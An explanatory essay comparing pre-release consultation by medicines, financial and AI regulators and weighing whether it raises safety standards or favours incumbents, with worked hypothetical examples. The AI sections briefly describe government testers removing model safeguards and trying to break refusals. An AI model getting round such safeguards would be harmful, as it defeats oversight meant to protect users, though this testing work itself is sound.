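# Do consultations with regulators before release raise safety standards or entrench incumbents?

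## What consultation before release is and how it works

Pre-deployment consultation is any exchange between a developer and a regulator or government tester before a product's release. It may be written advice, a meeting, a supervised trial on real customers, or a government-run test. Medicines agencies in the United States and Europe offer it to drug companies, and some financial regulators offer it to banks and technology firms. Since 2023, government institutes have also tested advanced AI models, some of them before release. Supporters expect consultation to catch faults and raise standards, while critics expect it to favour incumbents (firms already established in a market) over entrants (firms trying to get into it). Others doubt that it changes much unless the law requires it.

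A hypothetical company of twelve people has a single drug for chronic kidney disease, data from animals and a plan for trials in people. The founders do not know whether the regulator will accept the animal studies as enough to begin, or what they will have to prove later. If a fall in urine protein counts as evidence that the drug works, the final trial can be short and fairly small. If they have to show that fewer patients' kidneys fail, it will take years and many more patients. The founders can ask the regulator instead of guessing, since they would discover a wrong guess only after the money was gone and patients had taken part in a study of little use to anyone.

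### An FDA pre-submission meeting

In the United States the company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it gives the drug to anyone. Before filing, it can ask for a pre-IND meeting. This is one kind of pre-submission meeting, a formal meeting with the FDA before a company files an application. (In official usage the word "pre-submission" belongs to medical devices, according to NCATS's *Participate In Initial Industry-FDA Meetings*, a guide from a US government research centre, but the process is much the same.)

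The founders first send a written request stating the meeting's purpose, agenda, attendees and exact questions. In its August 2026 guidance, the FDA (2026) recommends no more than ten questions, counting every sub-question. The agency replies within 21 days and can decline the request, for instance because it comes too early. If it agrees, it schedules the meeting within 60 days of receiving the request. The company must send a briefing package, including a summary of the data behind each question, at least 30 days before the meeting.

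FDA staff then send preliminary answers no later than two days before the meeting. If these answer all the company's questions, it can ask to cancel, and the written answers become the official record. For a pre-IND request, the agency may decide from the start to reply only in writing, even if the company wanted to talk. If the meeting goes ahead, an FDA official chairs it and nobody may record it. The FDA issues the official minutes within 30 days. A company that remembers the meeting differently can object, but the FDA decides whether to amend them.

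Some of the FDA's replies settle very little. According to *Pre-IND Meetings*, a guide for small innovators from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency may say that a plan "appears to be sufficient" but leave the final decision until it reviews the application. The FDA does, however, expect a company to keep any commitment it makes, so NIH suggests that unsure founders simply tell the agency they will consider its advice. NIH also strongly recommends that newcomers work with a regulatory expert, whom a company of twelve will probably have to hire.

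The FDA sorts these meetings into six types:

- Type B covers planned milestones, such as the pre-IND meeting and the meeting before an application to sell the drug. A company can generally have one of each per product.
- Type B (end of phase) falls between stages of human testing, above all after the mid-sized phase 2 trials and before the large phase 3 trials that decide approval.
- Type C takes in most other development questions. The founders could use it to ask about urine protein, if nobody has yet won approval in that disease on such a measure.
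- Type D is for narrow follow-ups on no more than two topics.
- INTERACT meetings come before the pre-IND stage and are for unusually novel products.
- Type A is for programmes that have stalled or face an important safety issue.

The FDA can stop a trial, which is called a clinical hold, or send a letter refusing to accept an application for review. These powers give its advice force, and either action is a reason to request a Type A meeting. Requesting a meeting is voluntary, except that a company that wants to file despite such a refusal must first request and attend one.

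### EMA scientific advice

The same founders can take their plan to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which gives non-binding scientific advice in answer to a company's questions about how to develop and test a medicine. The company must propose an answer to each question, and the agency responds to that proposal. EMA's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance* gives examples of suitable questions, such as whether a planned study would last long enough and include enough patients, or whether its planned measures of benefit are valid. *EMA Scientific Advice* (Gravanis, 2024) explains that a company may ask whether a planned study would be adequate to support authorisation, but not whether its finished phase 3 results are.

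EMA's *European Medicines Agency Guidance for Applicants seeking scientific advice and protocol assistance* (2025) sets out the timetable. Two members of the Scientific Advice Working Party, a standing group of up to 36 experts and a chair, coordinate each request. Each gathers a team of assessors from national medicines agencies, and the coordinators send in their first reports by about day 20. The whole working party discusses the reports around day 30. If it needs nothing more from the company, the procedure ends at about day 40. If members disagree with the plan or with one another, they can call the company in for a discussion, usually of 90 minutes, and finish at about day 70. Either way, EMA's committee for human medicines adopts the final letter. The company has to apply about four weeks before the timetable starts, or eight weeks before if it wants a preparatory meeting. EMA provides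 this meeting at no extra charge and urges first-time users to have one.

The letter binds neither the agency nor the company. But when the company later applies for authorisation, the EMA considers how closely it followed the advice, and any departure needs a good justification. The people who give the advice are not necessarily those who will assess the application, as Nurminen and Kallio (2023) of the Finnish Medicines Agency point out, and the later assessors are free to disagree. They should still apply the same standards of evidence, because according to Regnström (2017), in *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews*, the advice reflects the standards that the committee will use at approval.

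The EMA keeps its detailed advice confidential while a medicine is being developed and assessed. Once the medicine is authorised, the agency's public assessment report includes a summary of the company's questions and the agency's answers. Since 2019 these reports have also recorded whether the company's final studies followed the advice. The EMA does not routinely publish the same summary for medicines that are never authorised, so the cases researchers can easily study are mostly successes.

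Companies pay for the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) advice before the work starts. One published text of the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)721* (2022), which set out the agency's fees, lists €98,400 for a request covering manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal work, and clinical trials. Small and medium-sized firms get 90% off, according to EMA's *Fees for human medicines*, so they would pay €9,840 at that rate. They would pay nothing if their drug had orphan status, which the EU grants to medicines for rare diseases. The discount is only for firms established in the European Economic Area. As an incentive to use the advice, the EMA may also waive the fee for evaluating a small firm's application if the firm took the advice into account but still failed to win authorisation.

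### A financial sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test a product on real customers, within set limits and under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs one for financial services. The FCA's examples of suitable candidates include a debt adviser that uses customers' bank data to work out their financial position.

FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* lists five tests that such a firm must pass: the business must fall within the FCA's remit, the idea must be new, consumers must benefit, the firm must be ready, and it must need the help. The last test favours entrants. Incumbents may apply, but having a dedicated FCA supervisor or a large compliance department counts against an applicant. The readiness test somewhat favours established firms, since the FCA looks for a developed testing plan, the resources to carry it out, and the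 means to compensate customers if something goes wrong. A start-up with very few resources may struggle to show all three.

The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes the steps. FCA staff first screen applications within two to three weeks. Firms rejected at this stage get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. A panel of senior officials then carries out the full assessment, which takes 8 to 12 weeks. An accepted firm gets a case officer and agrees a testing plan and safeguards. If it plans to carry out a regulated activity, it also applies for a restricted authorisation that permits only the agreed test. Tests usually last around six months. The firm then has three months to submit a final report, and if the test went well, it can apply to have the restrictions lifted and trade as a fully authorised firm.

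According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the regulator can waive or modify one of its own rules for a sandbox test if the rule is too difficult to meet, but it cannot waive national or international law. It can promise in writing to take no disciplinary action during the test, though the firm stays liable to its customers. It also gives "informal steers" on what a new product might mean under the rules. Firms follow these at their own risk, and the FCA may change its mind. The regulator keeps proposals confidential but publishes the names of the firms it accepts.

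### An AI access agreement

Britain and the United States have no comparable application process for advanced AI models. They rely on pre-deployment access agreements, under which a developer voluntarily lets a government body test a model before release. Two bodies do most of this testing: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

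In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that the same companies agreed to testing by UK AISI. A test begins when the developer gives the government access to the model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators can see what it could do for someone who had got past its refusals. Staff from other parts of government can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By the time of the announcement CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

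The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes a pilot method with three levels of effort. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they reveal something worrying, or a marked jump in ability, staff spend a week or two probing the model manually and trying to break its safeguards. For the most serious cases, the institute brings in outside specialists and sometimes studies whether people perform a task better with the model's help, which can take several weeks. The developer gets the findings and can use them, for example, to strengthen a safeguard that testers got around.

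What the developer does with the findings is its own affair. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", and UK AISI uses the same adjective for its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A good result is no certificate either: in 2024 the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for anyone to declare a model safe on the strength of such tests. Publication varies. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, UK AISI released findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic kept that model from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks, and the decision was the company's own. (A US order of June 2026 has since singled out models whose hacking ability passes a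 classified threshold.)

| Procedure | Voluntary? | Does the answer bind anyone? | Who sees it? | Can the body stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA pre-submission meeting | Yes, with rare exceptions | No final ruling, but the FDA expects the company to keep its commitments | The company and the FDA | Yes, by halting trials or refusing the application |
| EMA scientific advice | Yes | No, but the company must justify departures | The company; the public gets a summary after authorisation | Not through advice, but its committee can later find against the medicine |
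| FCA sandbox | Yes | The limits on the test do; informal steers do not | The firm and the FCA, which names accepted firms | Yes, for regulated activities, by refusing authorisation |
| AI access agreement | Yes | No | The developer and government; some findings become public | Neither institute describes such a power |

The last column matters because a drug company asks for advice knowing that the same agency will later judge its application, so even a non-binding letter helps it predict that judgement. An AI developer that receives a worrying finding under an access agreement has its own reasons to act on it, perhaps including its reputation, but no licensing decision follows. Medicines agencies also mostly comment on a plan, and the company does the testing. With AI, the government does its own testing, and the model may be close to release, when there is less time to change anything.

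### What "raising standards" and "entrenching" can mean

Suppose FDA staff tell the kidney company that a fall in urine protein is not enough evidence, and that it should measure kidney function over two years. If the company changes its trial and wins approval, did the meeting raise standards?

Consultation clearly raises safety standards in one sense when it leads a company to meet a standard it would otherwise have missed. This effect is the easiest to measure. Researchers can check whether companies that receive advice change their trial designs and win approval more often.

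Consultation may not give patients a safer or better drug. If kidney function is a sounder guide to patients' health than urine protein, the longer trial may expose a drug that does not work. If the FDA merely prefers a measure it is used to, the company has learned how to satisfy the agency and patients are no better off. Approval rates cannot distinguish between these cases, so researchers need evidence from after release, such as injuries, safety warnings and withdrawals, or, for an AI model, misuse and failed safeguards.

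Consultation may also change the standard itself. The EMA counts scientific advice among the main sources for updating its published guidelines, so an answer given privately to one company can become a rule for all of them. The rule can become stricter or only clearer, and a clearer rule helps firms that never asked for advice. It can also become looser if the regulator gives way to arguments from the firms it talks to.

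Entrenchment means a lasting advantage that incumbents gain from the procedure rather than from better products. People who say consultation entrenches incumbents mean at least four different things.

**Unequal use** means that large firms consult more often than small ones. Small firms may be deterred by fees or the cost of expert help, or they may not know the service exists. Counting requests by firm size is enough to detect unequal use.

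**Unequal benefit** means that the same consultation helps one firm more than another. An incumbent told to run a longer trial can pay for it, but our twelve founders may not be able to. Consultation could also help the small firm more. The EMA considers advice particularly useful to developers with limited knowledge of medicines regulation, and a company on its fortieth drug presumably has less to learn from a meeting than a company on its first.

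**Unequal influence** over the rules can arise if advice feeds into guidelines, because the firms that ask the most questions decide which problems the regulator thinks about and can argue for their preferred answers. Entrants then have to follow rules shaped in conversations they were not part of. Confidentiality makes this hard to show, because someone would have to trace a rule back to the conversations behind it.

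Most critics ultimately worry about **less competition**, meaning that fewer firms enter the market, or they enter later, so incumbents keep their customers for longer. Unequal use of consultation does not necessarily have this effect, because large firms could take up most of a regulator's appointments while small firms entered the market just as fast as before. Evidence of less competition has to come from market data on entry, investment, survival and market shares.

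### Selection effects

Nearly all the evidence on these questions compares firms that consulted with firms that did not. Such comparisons are vulnerable to selection effects, where outcomes differ because different kinds of firms consult, rather than because consulting changed anything.

Suppose 100 companies each apply to sell one drug. Fifty are experienced and win approval 80% of the time. The other fifty are newcomers and win approval 40% of the time. Advice from the regulator has no effect on anyone's chances, but 40 of the experienced companies ask for it and only 10 of the newcomers do. Among the 50 companies that took advice, 36 win approval (32 experienced and 4 newcomers), or 72%. Among the 50 that did not, 24 win approval (8 experienced and 16 newcomers), or 48%. Advice appears to raise the approval rate by 24 percentage points, but the whole difference arises because experienced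 companies were more likely to ask for it.

In this example, the gap disappears when experienced companies are compared with each other and newcomers with each other. This is harder to do with real data. Company size is easy to record, and Regnström reports that it did predict success at the EMA, but nobody records how well a company is managed or how promising its molecule is. Compliance with advice has the same problem, because a company that follows a recommendation to enrol more patients may be one that could afford to, or one that was confident enough in its drug to pay for the test.

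The bias can also run the other way. The EMA recommends advice when existing guidelines do not cover an innovative medicine or when a company plans to depart from them. These cases are hard, so if they make up most requests for advice, advised companies may do no better than others even though the advice helped them.

In sandboxes and AI testing, the regulator also selects who takes part. The FCA admits firms that already have a developed plan and the resources to carry it out, so they would probably do better than the average start-up even without a sandbox. UK AISI has concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best in existence, which come from a handful of developers, so comparing tested with untested models would partly mean comparing those developers with everyone else. Allocating places by lottery would solve this problem, because only chance would separate the firms that took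 part from those that did not, but none of these bodies describes holding one. Researchers therefore have to compare firms that look alike, or the same firm before and after taking part, and argue about the factors they could not measure.

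## The case that early consultation raises safety standards

Supporters of early consultation include medicines agencies, AI testing institutes and scholars of cooperative regulation, the approach in which officials try persuasion before punishment. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Developers know their own product best, and regulators know what has failed elsewhere.
2. A fault costs less to fix before the design is settled.
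3. Regulators who see products early learn about new technology sooner.
4. What regulators learn passes into guidance that binds or helps every firm.

If all four hold, the firms that consult make safer products and everyone else gets better rules. Many supporters add that small firms gain the most, because they have the least experience of their own.

### What each side knows

A company can see far more of its own product than an outsider can. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how governments enforce rules on business, describes an Australian drug plant owned by an American firm. Three inspectors from the firm's headquarters visited twice a year for over a week, while the government sent one inspector once a year for a day.

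Officials see many companies. The FDA (2017) counts thousands of exchanges a year with companies testing drugs in people. Ayres and Braithwaite think government inspectors are especially useful where they can carry ideas from the best firms to the worst, as in nursing homes. They also discuss MER/29, a drug that ended in disaster. Two competitors had tested it and found it dangerous, but told only its maker, Richardson-Merrell, which ignored them. Ayres and Braithwaite use the case to argue for a trade body that could collect such warnings. A regulator that companies talk to early could also collect them.

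But a company may prefer to keep quiet. One American drug executive told Braithwaite that staff had instructions to answer FDA inspectors' questions and volunteer nothing.

### Why a company would be open with a regulator

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer builds on the work of John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The company turns on the regulator by evading the law, and the regulator turns on the company by punishing it. Scholz recommends that regulators play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first, punishing a company that cheats, and forgiving it as soon as it stops.

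An example with invented scores shows how repeated meetings can give a company a reason to be open with its regulator. The company scores 3 points each time it is open with a helpful regulator and 5 points if it deceives one, but only 1 point per meeting once the two are in conflict. If they will meet only once, deception scores higher. But if they expect to meet five times on average, and neither knows which meeting will be the last, openness scores about 15 points in total. Constant deception scores about 9, with 5 points from the first meeting and 1 from each of the other four.

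Incumbents with dozens of drugs can expect many more meetings than that. Even the kidney company, with its single drug, might meet FDA staff before its first human trial, before phase 3 and before it applies for approval, so it has some reason to be open too.

Ayres and Braithwaite think that money is only part of why companies follow rules. In Braithwaite's interviews, managers often said that they followed rules because it was right or because it was the law, and some took costly steps that nobody would have punished them for skipping. Treating such people as cheats can make them less cooperative. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays and recalled 1.2 million bottles. Its executives said they felt discouraged when a government press release gave the impression that the FDA had found the problem and forced the recall.

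Some companies will exploit a regulator who only persuades, so Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a pyramid of responses. Officials start with advice and persuasion, then move up through heavier penalties to the loss of a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite expect an agency with severe penalties in reserve to achieve more through persuasion and to need those penalties less often.

Their book is mainly about businesses already operating, but the FDA's meetings fit the theory well. The agency's comments on a trial are advisory unless they come with a clinical hold, and every company knows that a hold is possible. AI access agreements fit the theory badly, because the testers don't describe having any such power. Some supporters of AI testing want to change this. In a May 2026 letter to President Trump, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) welcomed CAISI's new agreements, but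 also asked for federal contracts to depend on a completed evaluation and for a permanent office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties.

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. An official who deals with the same few companies for years can build trust with them, or sell them favours. Their remedy is "tripartism", which brings in a third party, such as a union or a consumer group. This group sees everything the regulator sees, joins the negotiations, and can take the company to court if the regulator will not. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite still holds that without such a group, money will corrupt regulation.

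The EMA involves patients, but in a much weaker role than the one Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. Patients have contributed to its scientific advice for many years, according to *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA* (Murphy, Bere and colleagues, 2022). The agency often asks them for written comments or invites them when it meets the company. They can comment on the company's plan, but they have no power to enforce anything.

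### Fixing faults early

In a letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, the European Medicines Agency (2017) argued that early advice protects patients in trials. A badly designed trial exposes them to an untested drug and may produce no useful evidence. Better design also reveals a drug's risks and benefits sooner.

In an example with invented figures, the kidney company could run either of two trials. A short trial measuring urine protein would cost €30 million and take two years. A long trial measuring kidney function would cost €50 million and take four. The agency will accept only the long trial, but the founders do not know this.

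| | The company asks first | The company finds out when it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | Long trial: €50 million | Short trial, then long trial: €80 million |
| Fee, experts and preparation for advice | €0.2 million | None |
| Time | 4 years and 3 months | 7 years, including a year's review |
| Patients in a trial that could not support approval | None | 400 |

Consulting the regulator first saves almost €30 million and nearly three years. A large firm could absorb the loss, but the kidney company would probably have closed before starting the second trial.

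Advice saves money only when a company's plan has a fault, and officials can misjudge whether it does. Suppose 100 companies have similar plans for a short trial, and the agency would eventually have rejected 30 of them. Accurate advice saves those 30 companies a total of €900 million and costs all 100 companies a total of €20 million, for a net saving of €880 million. But officials have little data early on, and may ask for a long trial out of caution when a short one would have been enough. Each such mistake costs a company €20 million, so making it with 44 of the other 70 companies would cancel the net saving. The delay would also harm patients, who would wait two more years for a drug that works.

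Agencies correctly reply that their advice is not binding, so a company with good reasons can depart from it. But this freedom probably helps an incumbent more than a newcomer, which may not dare to ignore the people who will judge its application.

There is some evidence that early meetings save time. In 2014, NIH reported on a study by FDA researchers of all the drugs approved between 2010 and 2012. Development took 10 to 15 years on average, but three to six years less when the developer had met the FDA before starting human trials. One plausible reason is that applications missing important information lead to clinical holds, which a meeting could prevent. Selection effects could explain part of the difference, though, and the study left out drugs that were never approved.

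How much early testing of AI models helps depends on the fault. Developers can often strengthen a filter or another safeguard shortly before release, and government testers have found weaknesses in such safeguards. Removing a dangerous ability from a model is likely to take longer. Even a test before release may come too late, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out after unauthorised users got into Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model. The group therefore wants developers to report security incidents whether or not they have released the model.

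### Learning about new technology sooner

Ayres and Braithwaite warn that detailed regulations tend to lock in the safety methods of the year they were written. They prefer to let companies propose their own rules for the government to approve and enforce. American coal mines already worked partly in this way. Mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting roofs and controlling dust, and they talked informally with officials before submitting anything unusual. Officials could approve most plans with a couple of days' work, but an innovative one could take up to 30 days, which let them learn about a new technique before anybody relied on it underground.

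The EMA also says that early contact gives the people who will later assess a medicine an overview of it, which makes their assessment more efficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise wants the government to use CAISI for AI reviews because CAISI already has technical expertise and a record of past evaluations.

Critics worry that an expert who has approved a trial's design may be reluctant to admit later that the trial was poor. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* (2019) examined how often the same person coordinated the EMA's advice on a medicine and then assessed it. In about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the two lead assessors had also coordinated the advice. In one case each year, both had.

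The EMA replied that experts in some fields are scarce and that excluding them could harm public health. It added that no individual decides alone, since a committee of about 30 discusses every medicine. The Ombudsman accepted that the EMA needed the best experts, but pointed out that lead assessors write the drafts that everyone else discusses. Because she was concerned about the risk and the appearance of bias, she asked the agency to separate advising from assessing as far as possible and to make sure that at least one lead assessor had played no prominent part in the advice. Separating the roles would reduce the risk of bias, but the agency would lose some of the efficiency it claims for early contact.

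### Turning private answers into public guidance

The fourth premise is that consultations also benefit firms that never consult. For example, the EMA uses the advice it gives companies to update its guidelines. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested a more direct route, a public register of the rules that companies had written for themselves. Small firms could copy rules from it.

Early consultation raises safety standards only if the public can see the results. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that the White House was keeping its framework for frontier AI confidential. The group warned that sharing such a framework with only the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models, and it thought smaller and open-source developers would lose out. The complaint carries some weight because the group supports government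 testing and four months earlier had praised the plan to screen models.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) defends keeping its advice secret while a medicine is in development, because it fears that publication would discourage research. Companies told the European Ombudsman that they would hesitate to ask for advice if competitors could read the answers. Many of the academics and campaigners who responded to the Ombudsman's consultation wanted more than the summary that the EMA publishes after authorisation. Some asked the agency to publish the advice itself after authorisation, so that other researchers could learn from it and the public could see which companies had sought exemptions from the guidelines.

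Supporters of AI testing tend to emphasise openness. The Office of Senator Budd (2026), in a letter about CAISI, argued that publishing what testers find helps future researchers and the whole field. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a public catalogue of methods and findings that would leave out trade secrets and anything dangerous. The first and fourth premises are in tension here, because companies are more likely to be open with officials if the conversation stays private, but other firms learn nothing until someone publishes the lesson.

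### Why small firms might gain most

The EMA made the case for small firms in its letter to the Ombudsman, and the agency's governing regulation calls for advice structures especially for small and medium-sized firms.

Suppose that half of the 100 companies in the example are newcomers and half are incumbents, and that 25 of the 30 faulty plans belong to newcomers. Accurate advice then saves the average newcomer €15 million and the average incumbent €3 million, before the cost of asking. Newcomers gain more only because they make more mistakes.

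The European Medicines Agency has used success rates to persuade small firms to seek its advice. In the agency's *European SME Week*, its head of scientific advice, Spiros Vamvakas, said that companies that request and follow advice succeed 90% of the time, compared with 30% for those that do not comply with it. These rates do not show that small firms gain more than large ones, and selection effects could account for some of the gap.

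In AI, small firms have argued mainly for public standards. In March 2025 the AI Innovators Alliance (2025), a group of more than 20 founders, executives and investors, wrote to David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The group asked the new administration to back American standards for testing AI, and described the necessary research as the job of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). It feared that without clear standards, investors would hold back and small businesses would find it harder to build AI into their products.

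The first signatory was Eric Gastfriend, executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation. MacKenzie quotes him in the letter's press release, *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST*, as saying that programmes like the institute help startups by working with them and setting standards. Other groups had already made similar arguments. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) and its allies argued in a letter to the Senate, with 50 signatories, that putting the institute into law would give companies of all sizes a say in standards. Engine, a startup advocacy group, told Congress that startups routinely rely on expert guidance when they develop products.

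These letters are good evidence that some small firms wanted the institute's work to continue, but weaker evidence that private consultation helps small firms, because the founders did not ask for advice or tests for their own products. They expected to benefit from the standards that came out of the institute's work with others. Americans for Responsible Innovation would limit government reviews to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Under that plan, small firms would avoid the burden of testing, and their benefit would depend almost entirely on what the government published.

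### What the supporters' view predicts

If supporters are right, small firms should gain at least as much from consultation as large ones. For example, their success rates should rise by at least as much, or firms in regulatory sandboxes should raise money more easily than similar firms outside them.

If early consultation raises safety standards, medicines developed with advice should also cause fewer unexpected injuries and be withdrawn from the market less often, and tested AI models should be harder to misuse. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reported on a study by EMA staff in which companies that followed advice were more likely to win authorisation, but approval rates alone cannot show whether the products were safer.

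Finally, regulators should turn their private advice into public rules that other firms can use. If they answer the same question privately for one company after another and never publish a general answer, the benefits will stay with the companies that asked.

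## The case that it protects incumbents, and the case that it changes little

Critics who think consultation entrenches incumbents expect the companies that ask most often to accumulate private answers from regulators. Other critics doubt that a voluntary conversation changes much, and worry that it takes the place of a law that would. The two criticisms are hard to reconcile, because a procedure that changes nothing can hardly keep entrants out, although it can still cost them money.

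### Why an industry might want regulation

The entrenchment argument owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and benefit from it. He thought an industry with political power would seek rules instead of cash because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it, while a limit on entry keeps the benefit for existing firms. America's Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen for decades while the freight they carried grew, even though truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year.

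Critics can easily extend Stigler's argument to consultation, though he was not writing about it. If a procedure before release slows newcomers more than incumbents, incumbents have a reason to support it and help design it, so a large company's enthusiasm for early testing is grounds for suspicion.

Stigler's article is less one-sided than its reputation suggests. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler also thought that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does. When the government limited oil imports, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. The EMA's 90% discount for small firms fits this pattern. A retrospective in ProMarket, fifty years after the article appeared, listed overclaiming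 first among the article's weaknesses and gave the "as a rule" sentence as the main example.

### Raising rivals' costs

An incumbent that cuts its prices to drive out a competitor loses money while it does so. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) argues that making the competitor's business more expensive is usually a better strategy. Even if the competitor stays open, it sells less once its costs rise, and the incumbent can immediately charge more or take a larger share of the market. A compulsory product standard can raise a competitor's costs in this way at almost no cost to a firm that already meets it.

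The strategy pays if the market price rises by more than the incumbent's own average cost. In Salop and Scheffman's model, if the incumbent keeps its output the same, the price rises by

Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − s) × e)]

where ΔMC is the increase in what it costs rivals to make one more unit, s is the incumbent's market share, and ε and e measure how strongly buyers and rival producers respond to price. With invented figures, suppose the incumbent has half the market, ε is 0.5 and e is 1. The bracket then comes to 2. A rule that adds $10 to rivals' costs per unit raises the price by $5, so if the rule adds only $1 to the incumbent's own costs, the incumbent gains $4 on every unit.

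Consultation is mostly a one-off cost, though, and does not make the next unit more expensive to produce. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, explain why a one-off cost can still matter. A firm will enter a market only if it expects a price that covers all its costs, including one-off costs. If consultation protects incumbents in this way, it does so by keeping other firms out, and the effect should show up more in data on entry than in the costs of firms already selling.

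The same economists warn against assuming bad motives, because a rule can both help consumers and enrich some producers. They also found little conclusive evidence that the pursuit of such profits alone explained safety and environmental laws.

### The same cost for a large firm and a start-up

In a hypothetical case, a large AI firm and a start-up each spend $500,000 on staff and lawyers for a government test, and each waits 30 days to release a model. The large firm has many products, and the new model will bring in 5% of its revenue, while the start-up has only one model.

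| | Very large firm | Start-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue | $100 billion | $5 million |
| Cost of preparing for the test | $500,000 (0.0005% of revenue) | $500,000 (10%) |
| Annual revenue from the delayed model | $5 billion | $5 million |
| Revenue lost in 30 days | $411 million (0.41%) | $411,000 (8.2%) |
| Total burden | 0.41% | 18.2% |

The start-up bears a burden about 44 times as large relative to its revenue. It may also have to explain the delay to investors deciding whether to put in more money.

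But the large firm loses a thousand times as many dollars from the wait, so it has a strong reason to lobby for a faster procedure. An incumbent that wanted to burden its rivals would do better to support extra paperwork than extra delay. A government can also exempt small firms, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for AI reviews. A discount on fees alone would help less, because in this example the start-up spends the whole $500,000 on its own preparation.

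### How a neutral regulator can favour established firms

Stigler thought that researchers should infer a law's real purpose from its effects, so if large firms did well under a rule, they had probably wanted it. Carpenter (2004) shows in *Protection without Capture* why this inference can fail. He imagines an industry in which all firms have equal political influence and make equally good products, and finds that larger and older firms would still get faster approval.

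His regulator reviews a new drug without knowing how dangerous it is. The harm it has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger (roughly, how many people it would harm in a given period), z(t) is random noise, and σ is the strength of the noise. As results come in, the regulator's estimate of μ improves and its uncertainty shrinks. Approval pleases patients, which is worth an amount A to the regulator, but a dangerous drug would damage its reputation. Carpenter assumes that a recall cannot repair this damage, so the regulator treats approval as irreversible.

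Waiting therefore has a value, because the next results might reveal a danger. The regulator approves the drug only when its estimate of the danger falls to a threshold:

threshold = δA − the value of waiting

Here δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. Waiting is more valuable when the regulator is more uncertain, so a more uncertain regulator requires a lower estimated danger before it approves.

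Carpenter then lets firms differ in how careful they are. The regulator cannot see this directly, but it learns a little from every product a firm submits. In the simplest case, the regulator has approved all M of a firm's earlier products, and its uncertainty about the firm is 1/(1 + M). This is 1 for a firm with no earlier products, 0.5 after one product and 0.1 after nine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator will approve a familiar firm's drug once its estimated danger falls to 9, but requires 6 for an unknown firm. Both firms submit drugs with an estimated danger of 8. The familiar firm is approved now, while the unknown firm has to wait for more data. The familiar firm would still be approved first even if a slightly poor safety record had raised its drug's estimate to 8.5. Carpenter proves that this can happen when the record is not too bad and the review is fairly short.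 In a long review, the evidence about the drug matters more and the familiar firm's advantage shrinks.

Firms that bring out the first drug for a disease have another advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients press the regulator hardest when they have no treatment, and stop once they have a drug that works. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and every drug for it works in half the people who take it. The first drug helps 50,000 patients, the second helps 25,000 of those still without a treatment, and the third helps 12,500. The regulator has less reason to hurry with each new drug, and the biggest drop comes after the first. Even a second drug that worked in 90% of patients would help only 45,000 of the remaining 50,000. Large firms tend to enter new disease markets earlier, so they benefit more often.

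Carpenter's model has no meetings before submission, and adding them could help either newcomers or incumbents. If the regulator learns about firms from these meetings, it should learn much more about a newcomer than about a company it has known for years, so consultation could narrow the gap between them. But incumbents with many products hold many meetings, and if newcomers rarely ask for one, the gap could widen.

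The assumption that approval is irreversible also fits open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Microsoft, Meta and several start-ups, concedes that a developer loses control of such a model on release, but warns that premature restrictions would stifle competition. A government tester who reasoned like Carpenter's regulator would be slowest to clear these models, which many smaller companies build on.

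### Evidence from FDA reviews

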